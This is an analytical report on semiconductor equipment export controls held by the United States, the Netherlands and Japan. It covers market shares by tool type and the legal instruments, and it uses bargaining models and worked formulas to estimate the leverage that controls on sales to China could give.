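# How Much Bargaining Power Chipmaking Equipment Export Controls Give a Jurisdiction

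## Who makes chipmaking equipment and who controls its export

Chipmaking equipment turns wafers, which are blank discs of silicon, into finished computer chips. The factories that make advanced chips (fabs) buy most of their equipment from companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. All three governments require exporters to get a licence before shipping the most capable machines abroad. All three have tightened their rules since 2022, and China is the main buyer affected. A government that can withhold something others badly need may be able to demand political concessions in return for supplying it. How much these three governments could demand, from China and from one another, depends first on which country makes which machine and whose law governs the sale.

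Chipmakers spent $136.2 billion on equipment in 2025, according to *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* by the market research firm TechInsights. The industry association SEMI (2026) put the figure at $135.1 billion. ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, received $27.5 billion of this spending, about a fifth. The next largest suppliers were Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and KLA of the United States. Three Chinese firms were in the top 20, according to Financial News' *China Places Three Firms in Global Top 20 Semiconductor Equipment Makers* (2026).

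Leverage depends on market share in each kind of tool, and total revenue is a poor guide to it. A fab needs every step of its process to work, so the maker of a cheap tool with no substitute can stop production as surely as ASML can.

### From wafer to chip

A fab builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, it lays down a thin film, prints a pattern over it with light, cuts the pattern into the film, washes away the residue and checks the result.

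The best recent figures on who supplies chipmaking tools come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which used the revenues that toolmakers reported to TechInsights up to 2024. For some narrower kinds of tool, the latest market shares come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which used an edition of the same dataset from about 2021.

Deposition tools lay down the films, some of them only atoms thick. American companies dominate two of the main methods. Applied Materials leads in physical vapour deposition, which transfers material from a solid source onto the wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research are far ahead of their Chinese rivals in chemical vapour deposition, which grows a film out of reacting gases. Two Japanese companies, Kokusai and Tokyo Electron, make most of the tube furnaces that fabs buy. China has gained ground in the simpler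 kinds of deposition, but CSET puts its share below 1 percent in atomic layer deposition, the most advanced kind.

Some of these national shares depend on whether a company is classified by where it operates or by who owns it. Lin credits the United States with 90 percent of rapid thermal processing tools, which briefly heat the wafer, and includes Mattson Technology in that total. Mattson operates from the United States, but the Chinese investor Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016, and the US government has since blacklisted it. CSET counts Mattson's sales of another tool as Chinese. Classified by ownership, the American share of rapid thermal processing tools is below 90 percent.

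In lithography, a scanner prints the chip's pattern by shining light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light, and ASML is the only company that makes them. Most of these scanners go to TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. The next best machines are immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) scanners, which use 193-nanometre light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon make them for mass production, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*.

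Nikon is a weak alternative to ASML for immersion scanners. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* that ASML had roughly 90 percent of the immersion market in early 2025. Nikon sold 11 immersion scanners in the year to March 2024 and none in the nine months after that. The market is worth competing for because a fab can expose the same layer several times to print finer features than one exposure allows. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reportedly made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones with DUV machines.

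Even so, a scanner from ASML is of little use without Japanese equipment. Machines called tracks spread the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and Screen and Tokyo Electron supply nearly all the tracks that work with EUV and DUV scanners. According to Lin's figures, Japan also supplies 53 percent of advanced photomasks and the United States 40 percent.

Etching tools then carve the printed pattern into the film. Advanced chips need dry etching, which uses ionised gas instead of liquid chemicals and can cut smaller details. The United States leads overall, but Japan's Tokyo Electron leads in tools for etching insulators. In Lin's data, it had 60 percent of those sales and Lam Research had 36 percent, while Applied Materials and Lam together had 84 percent of sales of tools for etching conductors. A fab that lost its American suppliers could turn to Tokyo Electron for much of its insulator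 etching, but would have far less choice for etching conductors.

Japanese companies, chiefly Screen and Tokyo Electron, make most cleaning equipment. Fabs also polish the wafer flat between layers, mostly with machines from Applied Materials. But this equipment is simpler, and China's share of it rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023.

Fabs need inspection and measuring tools to find defects at every stage and trace them to the step that caused them. KLA's share of this segment is more than four times that of its nearest rival, Applied Materials, according to *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026), an analysis by the investor site 24/7 Wall St. Both companies are American, so inspection may be the segment where the United States least needs other countries' cooperation.

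| Tool | Share of world sales | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition, all kinds | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 | CSET |
| Physical vapour deposition | US 86%, China just over 10% | 2024 | CSET |
| Chemical vapour deposition | US 78%, China 7% | 2024 | CSET |
| Tube furnaces | Japan 84% | about 2021 | Lin |
| Lithography, all kinds | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 | CSET |
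| EUV scanners | Netherlands 100% | 2025 | TechInsights |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Netherlands about 90%, Japan the rest | early 2025 | van Gerven |
| Tracks | Japan 96% | about 2021 | Lin |
| Dry etching | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 | CSET |
| Wet etching and cleaning | Japan 72%, US 16% | about 2021 | Lin |
| Polishing | US 60% | 2024 | CSET |

These shares of company revenue do not show where machines were built, which matters under export law. Applied Materials states that half of its manufacturing takes place in Singapore, and CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* found that KLA and Lam Research have also invested heavily in plants abroad. The three leading countries together still produce most of the world's equipment exports at home. But a machine that an American company ships from Singapore to Shanghai never crosses the US border, so a law that covered only exports from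 American soil would not apply to it.

### The legal instruments

US law can bring a sale under export control in several ways, and the simplest is to list the item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, keeps a Commerce Control List that describes goods, software and know-how by technical parameters. A company may need a licence to export a listed item, depending on the destination, and BIS considers the buyer and the intended use before granting one.

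Other controls apply to goods that the list does not restrict. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how they work:

- End-user controls restrict sales to particular organisations. BIS names them on its Entity List, which includes Huawei, the memory-chip maker YMTC and the Chinese toolmaker Naura.
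- End-use controls restrict sales for a particular purpose. Since October 2022 an exporter has needed a licence to supply otherwise unrestricted items for advanced chip production in China. BIS first defined "advanced" as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND storage with 128 layers or more. It changed the definition in December 2024 and again the next month.
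- Services controls restrict what people do. American citizens and companies need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if no American goods or technology are involved.

BIS can also tell companies by letter that sales to a named customer now need a licence. These letters take effect at once because BIS does not have to publish a rule first.

Two more rules extend US jurisdiction to machines made abroad. The first is the de minimis rule, which subjects a foreign-made product to US export controls if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, but BIS has set it at zero for some items, so any controlled American content brings them under US controls.

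The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that come from a plant or machine that is itself such a product. In December 2024 BIS extended it to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. Chips made with American machines count as American for this purpose, so CSIS concludes that the rule treats effectively every chip in the world as American.

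The 2024 extension would have put every ASML scanner and every Tokyo Electron etcher under American licensing if BIS had not exempted exports from a list of allied countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan. It therefore mainly affects equipment shipped from places such as Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea and Taiwan. To control the best Dutch and Japanese machines, the United States still relies largely on Dutch and Japanese law.

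Allied export control law is narrower than US law. Most allied countries built their controls around multilateral agreements against the spread of weapons, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members, including Russia, set a common list of sensitive goods by consensus. Adding an item can take up to three years, and the founding document rules out measures aimed at any one state. Allied governments can add items to their own national lists, as the Netherlands and Japan have. But CSIS found no ally with a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, and none that had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese chip or AI companies as the United States has.

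The European Union has a common list of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, that require an export licence, but the exporter's national government decides whether to grant one. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation also lets a member state control goods that are not on the list, on grounds of public security or human rights. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other member states may then require licences for the same goods under Article 10, but do not have to. The Dutch government therefore decides whether ASML may export a scanner to China.

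### The rules from 2019 to 2024

The first important restriction came when ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer lapsed in 2019 and the Dutch government, after American lobbying, did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

On 7 October 2022, the United States imposed controls on high-performance chips, the equipment to make them, and American support for advanced Chinese fabs. It acted alone at first, but the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023, reportedly as part of an agreement with Washington. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation to require licences for ASML's newer immersion scanners, the NXT:2000i and later models, from 1 September 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures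 for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023).

American export rules covered two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, before Dutch rules did. In October 2023, when BIS widened its controls on chips and equipment, it set the de minimis threshold at zero for scanners of this class bound for advanced fabs. It made an exception for machines on the exporting country's own control list. The Netherlands had not yet listed these two models, so ASML had to ask Washington for permission to ship them. In September 2024 the Dutch government cited increased security risks and extended its licence requirement to more DUV machines (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The American exception then covered the two models, and ASML (2024) announced the same day that it would seek licences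 for them from The Hague instead. *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (van Gerven, 2024) points out that the change tightened Dutch law and also brought the whole immersion line under a single government.

The United States issued its last large package of export controls on 2 December 2024. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment as described above, and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors.

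### What each country restricts in December 2026

The United States has the widest controls. It restricts listed equipment, nearly any item meant for an advanced Chinese fab, and sales to companies on the Entity List. It has also kept extending its controls to individual customers. In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters ordering Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and others to halt some shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker (Reuters, *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, in The Standard). FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes such letters as the department's way to quickly halt sales to a specific foreign customer.

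The United States has suspended one large measure, the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on listed companies to firms they own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The most recent American rule, of 19 November 2026, deals with chips and with data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The official summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists no new controls on equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict ASML's business in China much further, but it was not yet law in late November, when the Dutch trade minister attacked it, as Quell reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML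 sales to China* (2026).

The Netherlands requires licences for EUV scanners and for all of ASML's immersion DUV scanners. Since 1 April 2025 it has also required them for certain measuring and inspection tools, as announced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025). The Dutch regulations, translated in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*, define what needs a licence by technology or performance. The government can still approve exports that need a licence. In April 2026 ASML was still selling equipment to Chinese customers and servicing it, which CNAS, a Washington think tank, criticised in *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026).

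The common EU list has begun to catch up with the Dutch one. The November 2025 edition included items that EU member states endorsed even though the multilateral groups had failed to agree on them unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. LexBlog's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) lists EUV lithography, dry etching and deposition equipment among the additions. A further update took effect on 20 November 2026 and added more deposition, EUV and wafer-cleaning equipment, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. German and Austrian toolmakers now need a licence to export these items too, but they apply to their own national governments for it.

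Japan's controls are based on the 23 types of equipment it listed in 2023, which include EUV and some immersion DUV scanners. Its end-user list is much narrower than the American one, naming organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Making advanced chips is not enough to put a company on it. Japanese law therefore allows a Japanese toolmaker to sell equipment outside the 23 types to a Chinese fab that the US bars Applied Materials and Lam Research from supplying.

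## What bargaining power is, and how it differs from denying technology

A government can control a machine that others need and still get nothing in return for supplying it. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. ASML's monopoly in EUV scanners and the Dutch licensing law are resources, which in Dahl's terms are only the base of power. The means would be a threat to refuse licences, and the scope would be what the threatened country might do in response.

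Dahl measured power as a change in probability. If a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 percent chance once his teacher threatens to fail him, the teacher's power over his reading is 0.98. If the threat makes no difference, the teacher has no power over it, however unpleasant failing would be. If the threat makes him less likely to read the book, the number is negative. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, describe a Cold War case that fits. The United States withdrew funding for Egypt's Aswan dam, and President Nasser moved closer to the Soviet Union.

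Negotiators also care about how much they get, which a probability doesn't measure. Bargaining power is the largest concession a jurisdiction can obtain by threatening a restriction, keeping one in place or offering to lift one. The imposer is the jurisdiction that restricts exports or threatens to, and the target is the one that would lose access.

### Dependence and the limit on demands

The idea that trade creates political power goes back to *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which the economist Albert Hirschman wrote with Nazi Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours in mind. If a small country sends much of its trade to one large partner, it would suffer badly if that trade stopped, while the partner would be barely affected. Hirschman thought this imbalance gave the large country influence even if neither side had planned it.

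Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by separating sensitivity, which is how much a disruption harms a country before it changes its policies, from vulnerability, which is the harm that remains after it has adapted. A Chinese fab would be sensitive to the sudden loss of any kind of American etching tool, but it is less vulnerable in insulator etching, where it could turn to Tokyo Electron if Japan allowed the sales. Vulnerability matters more in a long negotiation because the target can adapt during the talks.

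Clayton and his co-authors use the target's dependence to set a limit on what the imposer can demand. Under this limit, which they call the participation constraint, the target will agree only if agreeing leaves it no worse off than refusing. If China would lose 100 without access, it might make a concession that loses it 90, but it would reject one that loses it 110. A threat works by worsening the target's outside option, which is what the target is left with if there is no agreement. In their example, a threat to withhold ASML's machines from China has force only if China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

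*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), a later model by the same economists, calls the greatest cost that a dominant country can get a target to accept "Micro-Power". In the model, the dominant country makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it can push its demands up to that limit. When governments negotiate instead, the one imposing the controls will usually get less, because it also has something to lose if the talks fail.

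### A simple bargain

Suppose a cut-off would cause a loss of L to the target and C to the imposer, measured in the same units. L is the loss that remains after the target switches to its best substitutes. C is mostly the sales that the imposer's companies would lose. The imposer threatens a cut-off unless the target makes a concession that would be a loss of x to the target and a gain of x to the imposer.

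If they agree, trade continues, the target is down x and the imposer is up x. If they fail to agree, the target loses L and the imposer loses C. So agreement makes the target better off by L − x, and the imposer better off by x + C. These gains add up to L + C whatever the size of the concession. If the two sides split them equally, L − x = x + C, which gives:

**x = (L − C)/2**

With L = 100 and C = 20, the concession is 40. Each side is then 60 better off than it would be after a cut-off.

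The target would have paid up to 100 to avoid the cut-off, but it pays only 40 because the imposer also wants to avoid it. If the imposer would lose as much as the target, the formula gives zero. The formula also applies only if the target believes the threat, which it may not, since the imposer would lose 20 by carrying it out.

The equal split is a convention from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction in economics for two parties who are equally patient. If the imposer takes a share s of the joint gains, the concession becomes sL − (1 − s)C. In the same example, an imposer that takes three quarters of the gains obtains 70, and one that takes a quarter obtains 10. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed share, which has little evidence behind it. Knowing which side has the greater need for a deal does not determine the share, because the side with less need may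 be in more of a hurry.

### Does dependence buy political influence?

The most serious objection to this way of thinking comes from R. Harrison Wagner's *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), which argues that unequal dependence does not by itself give the less dependent country political influence. That country may have already used its strong position to get a better price, leaving it no leverage for politics.

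Suppose the imposer's companies raise their prices, and the target pays a total premium of p. The trade is now worth less to the target, so its loss from a cut-off falls to L − p, while the imposer's loss rises to C + p. The political concession becomes (L − C)/2 − p, so each unit collected through higher prices reduces it by one unit. At a premium of 40, nothing remains. The same is true when the target is more dependent. If L were 1,000, the imposer could collect 490 through prices, and the political concession would again be zero. Wagner likewise concluded that a large state that sets tariffs to get the most out of its trade eliminates any chance of using that trade for political influence.

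Such a state can still get a political concession, but it has to give up some of its economic gains in return. Suppose the target values avoiding a concession at 10, and the imposer values getting it at 25. A price cut worth between 10 and 25 would then leave both better off. Whether such a swap exists depends on how much each side cares about the political issue, not on which of them needs the trade more. The more dependent country could also get political concessions by accepting worse economic terms.

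Wagner's logic holds, but its premise probably fails for chipmaking equipment. Toolmakers sell to companies, and a fab will pay no more for a scanner than it expects to earn from it. The Chinese government may value domestic chip production far more than that, for military reasons or as protection against future sanctions. Toolmakers' prices do not capture this extra value, so a foreign government can still bargain over it. Wagner similarly allowed that governments may value trade differently from markets, and that when a supply interruption hits consumers, as with oil, a foreign supplier may have more bargaining power than its market power suggests.

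Political influence can also come without any obvious economic payment. Clayton and his co-authors recount that during the Suez crisis, the United States threatened to withhold financial support while the pound was under attack, and Britain withdrew its troops from the canal. The United States had leverage because it had been giving Britain something valuable without charging its full worth.

Evidence across many countries is less direct. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measured how far one country could hurt another by disrupting trade, and compared this with records of dealings between governments. The records covered millions of events, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). When one country's power over another grew, the two governments engaged and negotiated more. This finding fits Hirschman's theory, but it is a weak test of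 Wagner's, since more negotiation does not mean that the weaker side gave way. The engagement measure is also hard to interpret, as a discussant noted in the slides *Discussion of “International Power” by Ernest Liu and David Yang*. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, it jumps after an arms deal and also after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

Some theorists disagree with Wagner. Benson, Smith and Dong model countries that come to depend on each other over time in *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (2024). They find that dependence does give leverage in political disputes, and that this leverage can create incentives for war.

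So the formula still holds despite Wagner's objection, provided that L and C measure what each government would lose at the prices its companies now pay or charge. A high market share gives a government bargaining power only if the equipment is worth more to the target than the sellers already charge for it.

### When the imposer prefers denial

The discussion so far has treated a cut-off as a pure loss for the imposer, but governments often restrict exports to keep the target from having the technology. This is denial, and it seeks no concession. Clayton and his co-authors describe the Western export controls on the Soviet Union, which the allies coordinated through a committee called CoCom, as economic containment. Their examples of threats not to sell also include the Biden administration's 2025 framework for AI exports, which sorted countries into three tiers by their closeness to American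 interests. Citing a Carnegie Endowment analysis, they present that framework as an attempt to use exports as leverage for concessions.

The same control can both provide bargaining power and deny technology. *The Trade Dilemma and Its Resolution* (Cao and He, 2026) models a dominant country trading with a weaker adversary. Both countries gain from the trade, but it also strengthens the adversary in later conflicts. A government that worries about this gets a benefit from stopping the trade, and the simple bargain left that benefit out.

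Call that security benefit D. After a cut-off the imposer now ends up with D − C, where before it had −C. A concession of x therefore makes it better off by x + C − D, and splitting the gains equally gives:

**x = (L + D − C)/2**

The imposer will not accept a concession worth less than D − C, because it can get that much by cutting the target off. The target will not give up more than L, so if D − C is greater than L, no concession satisfies both.

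| Security benefit D | Least the imposer accepts | Most the target concedes | Concession | Each side's gain over a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any deal that costs it less than 20 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 30 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| 150 | 130 | 100 | no deal | none |

*In every row L = 100 and C = 20.*

At D = 50 the concession rises from 40 to 65, which is more bargaining power by the definition above. But the imposer gives up a security benefit to get it, so the deal leaves it only 35 better off than a cut-off would, compared with 60 when it had no security motive. As D rises further, the concession climbs until it reaches 100 at D = 120. Above that there is no deal, and the formula no longer applies. At D = 150, for example, it would give 115, which the target would refuse.

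This is why a control on a machine that China badly needs may win no concessions. If the US or Dutch government thinks Chinese access would be very dangerous, nothing China is willing to offer will be enough. The absence of a deal then reveals little about how much China needs the machine. For the same reason, a government cannot count one control both as protection for its security and as something to trade away.

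A deal on part of the package may still be possible. Suppose the 150 case covers two groups of machines, the most advanced ones with L = 40, C = 5 and D = 140, and older ones with L = 60, C = 15 and D = 10. The imposer will not sell the advanced machines for anything the target would offer. For the older ones, the formula gives a concession of 27.5. An imposer that cares mainly about denial can still have some bargaining power, but it comes from the machines that matter less to its security. This assumes that the target can use the older machines without the advanced ones, and that the older machines do not help it make the chips the imposer is worried about. The second assumption is probably hard to meet, because SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines.

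### Threats, controls in force and offers of relief

An imposer that threatens export controls demands a concession in return for letting the target keep the access it already has. If the threat works, trade continues and the imposer never bears the cost C. The threat may still weaken the imposer's position later. Clayton and his co-authors show that firms which expect to lose a foreign input shift production home in advance, so the imposer has less to withhold the next time.

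A control already in force harms the target, but wins a concession only if the imposer offers to lift it. The target cannot recover past losses by giving way, so only future losses give it a reason to concede. Suppose the target's loss of 100 and the imposer's loss of 20 build up evenly over ten years. After four years, the target still has 60 to lose and the imposer 12. If the control brings the imposer no security benefit, lifting it is then worth a concession of 24, down from 40 at the start. If the target has meanwhile learned to make half of the machines it needs, the remaining losses might be 30 and 6, and the concession 12. An imposer that wants to use a control for bargaining should bargain early. One that wants to deny the target technology has no such reason to hurry, although its control also becomes less effective as the target catches up.

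In an offer of relief, the imposer proposes to lift a control in exchange for a concession from the target. The arithmetic is the same as for a threat, applied to the losses still to come. But instead of doubting that the imposer would accept its own losses from a cut-off, the target doubts that the imposer would leave the control lifted once it had the concession. This doubt is greater when the imposer has a strong security motive. At D = 50 and C = 20, the imposer would be 30 better off if it took the concession and then restored the control. A sensible target would therefore offer only concessions it can reverse, such as continued exports of a material.

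Temporary relief from an export control combines an offer with a threat. The United States has suspended its Affiliates Rule only for limited periods, and can let the rule return if China stops cooperating. China can also be cautious about what it gives in return, since the suspension may soon end.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that the imposer gains as much from a concession as the target loses by making it. The two amounts are rarely equal, and if the imposer gains more, a deal may be possible where the formula rules one out. When D = 150, the imposer wants at least 130 and the target will give up at most 100. But if the imposer gains twice what the target loses, a concession that takes 80 from the target gives the imposer 160, and both prefer it to a cut-off. The target can also lose more than the imposer gains. A government may refuse a concession that is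 otherwise minor because giving way would humiliate it, and that humiliation is part of its loss.

It also treats the machines as the only issue. Clayton and his co-authors argue in their 2026 framework that a dominant country's power comes from combining threats, for example by threatening to cut off both semiconductor technology and access to the dollar-based financial system. A combined threat may win a larger concession than a threat about machines alone, but then it is hard to tell how much of the concession was due to the machines. The target can also bring in other issues by restricting its own exports, which makes the controls more damaging to the jurisdiction that imposed them.

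The bargain has only two parties, but the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each decide on their own exports. Wagner thought that unequal dependence would, if anything, matter less among several countries, because each can look for other partners.

Finally, this assumes that both sides know L, C and D. In practice each has a reason to mislead the other, since the target gains by making L look small and the imposer by hiding C. A mistake can also stop a deal. If the imposer believed that L was 250, it would ask for 115, and a target that would lose only 100 would refuse. The imposer might then carry out a cut-off that neither side wanted, even if it brought no security benefit.

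## Calculating what a cut-off would cost the target

The bargaining formula needs a number for L, the target's loss from a cut-off. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton and colleagues show how to calculate it from how much of the target's spending the imposer can cut off, how easily the target can replace what it loses, and how strongly its output depends on those inputs.

### The formula step by step

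Take a chip industry that spends a fixed budget on tools from many suppliers. Ω is the share of that budget going to suppliers that the imposer can stop from selling. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the industry can replace one supplier's tools with another's. If one supplier's tools become 1 percent dearer relative to another's, the industry buys about σ percent fewer of them relative to the other's. β stands for returns to scale: 1 percent more of every input gives β percent more output. The loss is then:

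**loss = β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))**

After a cut-off, the industry can still spend its whole budget, but only with the remaining suppliers. It gets less for its money because buying more of their tools doesn't fully make up for the missing ones. In the model, this has the same effect as multiplying the average price of tools by (1/(1 − Ω))^(1/(σ − 1)). If Ω is 85 percent and σ is 5, then 1/(1 − Ω) is 6.67 and its fourth root is 1.61, so tools in effect cost 61 percent more. The same budget buys 62 percent as much as before, and if β is 1, output falls by 38 percent.

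The formula gives this loss as a natural logarithm, 0.47 in the example. The share of output that survives is (1 − Ω)^(β/(σ − 1)), which makes the results easier to read:

| σ | Imposer controls 50% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 50% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 16% | 38% | 53% | 68% |
| 10 | 7% | 19% | 28% | 40% |

*Share of output lost, with β = 1.*

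At σ = 2 and β = 1, the share of output the industry loses equals the share of inputs the imposer controls. β matters much less than σ. With σ = 2 and 85 percent control, lowering β from 1 to 0.8 reduces the loss from 85 percent to 78 percent.

The formula works only when σ is above 1. At 1 or below, losing any input stops production in the model, however little that input cost. Ω also counts spending on domestic suppliers, whom the imposer cannot cut off. Large economies produce more of what they use, so they are harder to hurt.

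### Why the last few percent of supply matter

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) stress that an imposer's power rises steeply as its control of an input nears 100 percent. They argue that an imposer with 95 percent control has far more power than one with 85 percent, because the additional 10 percent available elsewhere gives a medium-sized country a workable alternative. The table shows the same pattern at σ = 5. Going from 5 to 15 percent control raises the target's output loss by about 3 percentage points, while going from 85 to 95 percent raises it by 15.

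Some of this steepness comes from measuring losses in logs, which count every halving of output as equally bad. When control rises from 85 to 95 percent, the log loss rises by 58 percent whatever σ is, but at σ = 2 the share of output lost rises by only 12 percent, from 85 to 95 percent. Which measure is better for L depends on what the target would do with its last few chips. If its government needs them for weapons, losing them would do far more harm than losing the first few, and the log loss is more accurate. If they would have gone into ordinary phones, the plain percentage is better.

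When an alternative supplier weakens the imposer's power over a country, it does not gain that power itself. According to the paper, a rival with a tenth of the market can free a smaller country from much of the pressure without gaining much power over it.

An earlier version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) uses Russian finance as an example. After the sanctions that followed the invasion of Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own payment messaging system and turned to other providers. The paper estimates that the US-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from 94 to 84 percent and that, by its measure, the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved between 2014 and 2021. The drop in share lowers the log loss in the simple formula by only 35 percent. The paper's fuller model also counts Russia's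 total spending on foreign financial services, which fell as well.

The Russian case illustrates the formula well but is weak evidence for it, because the estimate relies on World Trade Organization figures that fill gaps in national reporting, while OECD input-output tables show a roughly stable coalition share. In the 2026 version, Clayton and colleagues moved the estimate to an appendix, made it conditional on the share having really fallen, and called the evidence "not conclusive". They had earlier said that the loss of power partly explained why the 2022 sanctions had a muted effect, and now say only that it might.

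### How easily buyers switch, and how long it takes

Most of the uncertainty comes from σ. Economists usually estimate it from how trade responds to tariffs, and they often report a "trade elasticity", which in these models is σ − 1. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for switching among foreign suppliers of goods, a common value in trade research, and at 1.78 for financial services. They halve these numbers for switching between foreign and domestic suppliers, because domestic products tend to be worse substitutes.

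Buying some tools domestically still noticeably reduces the loss. If the imposer controls 95 percent of the foreign tools a chip industry can buy, with σ at 6 and β at 1, an industry that bought only foreign tools would lose 45 percent of its output. One that already spent a fifth of its budget on domestic tools would lose 34 percent.

These values apply to buyers who have had time to adjust. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) studied tariff changes and estimated an elasticity of about 0.76 after one year and about 2 after seven to ten years. The lowest goods elasticity that Clayton and colleagues test comes from this study. For an immediate break in supply, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, use an elasticity of 0.5 between different kinds of input, which they say is within the range found in studies of supply disruptions.

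At 85 percent control, a σ of 6 gives a loss of 32 percent, a σ of 2 gives a loss of 85 percent, and any σ below 1 gives total collapse. All three could be right for the same target at different times. Clayton and colleagues state in their 2024 version that their measure describes the medium run, after producers have looked for substitutes. Using that measure for the first months after a cut-off would make the target look much safer than it is.

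None of these estimates is based on chipmaking equipment, and most are based on tariffs, which raise a price by some percentage but leave the supplier in the market. A ban removes the supplier, and nobody has shown that the same constant σ applies to both. For extreme cases, Clayton and colleagues themselves suggest models in which the elasticity varies.

### Applying the formula to chipmaking equipment

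The estimated loss can range from trivial to catastrophic depending on whose spending is measured. If China had bought all of the roughly $135 billion of chipmaking equipment sold in 2025, the spending would have equaled only about 0.7 percent of its roughly $19 trillion economy. At σ = 2, losing all that equipment would reduce China's output by 0.7 percent, and at σ = 5 by less than 0.2 percent. China actually buys only part of the world total, so the loss would be smaller still. A loss that small would give the jurisdiction imposing the cut-off very little bargaining power.

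*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the formula that separates sectors, but this version has the same problem. The national loss is proportional to the sector's share of spending, times log(1/(1 − ω)), divided by σ − 1, where ω is the imposer's share of the sector's supply. Suppose equipment takes 0.2 percent of national spending, σ is 2 and the constant of proportionality is 1. Control of 95 percent of supply then gives a loss of 0.6 percent, control of 99.9 percent gives a loss of 1.4 percent, and control of 100 percent gives an infinite loss.

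The paper compares this measure with what companies reported in earnings calls and analyst reports, and finds that the United States aims its export controls at sectors that score highly. The semiconductor supply chain accounted for 45 percent of the export-control pressure it recorded. So the measure may rank sectors sensibly even if its estimates of the size of the loss are unreliable.

If EUV scanners were treated as an essential input in their own right, the formula would put China's advanced chip output at zero, yet SMIC has reportedly made 7-nanometre chips without them. The relevant input is therefore the ability to print fine patterns, which DUV scanners also provide, though more slowly and expensively. Estimated dependence can range from total, if the analyst defines the input too narrowly, to almost none, if the definition is too broad.

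Limits in trade statistics lead researchers to use broad product categories. In their main estimates, Clayton and colleagues treat all goods and non-financial services as one bundle. China ranks last among the fourteen countries in their chart of American power in 2019. They warn that such a broad category hides chokepoints, and mention semiconductor supply chains as an example of what finer product codes might reveal. But finer trade data are noisier, precise elasticities are hard to find, and most countries publish no matching figures for domestic production. Even the six-digit international code for chipmaking machines groups scanners, etchers and deposition tools together.

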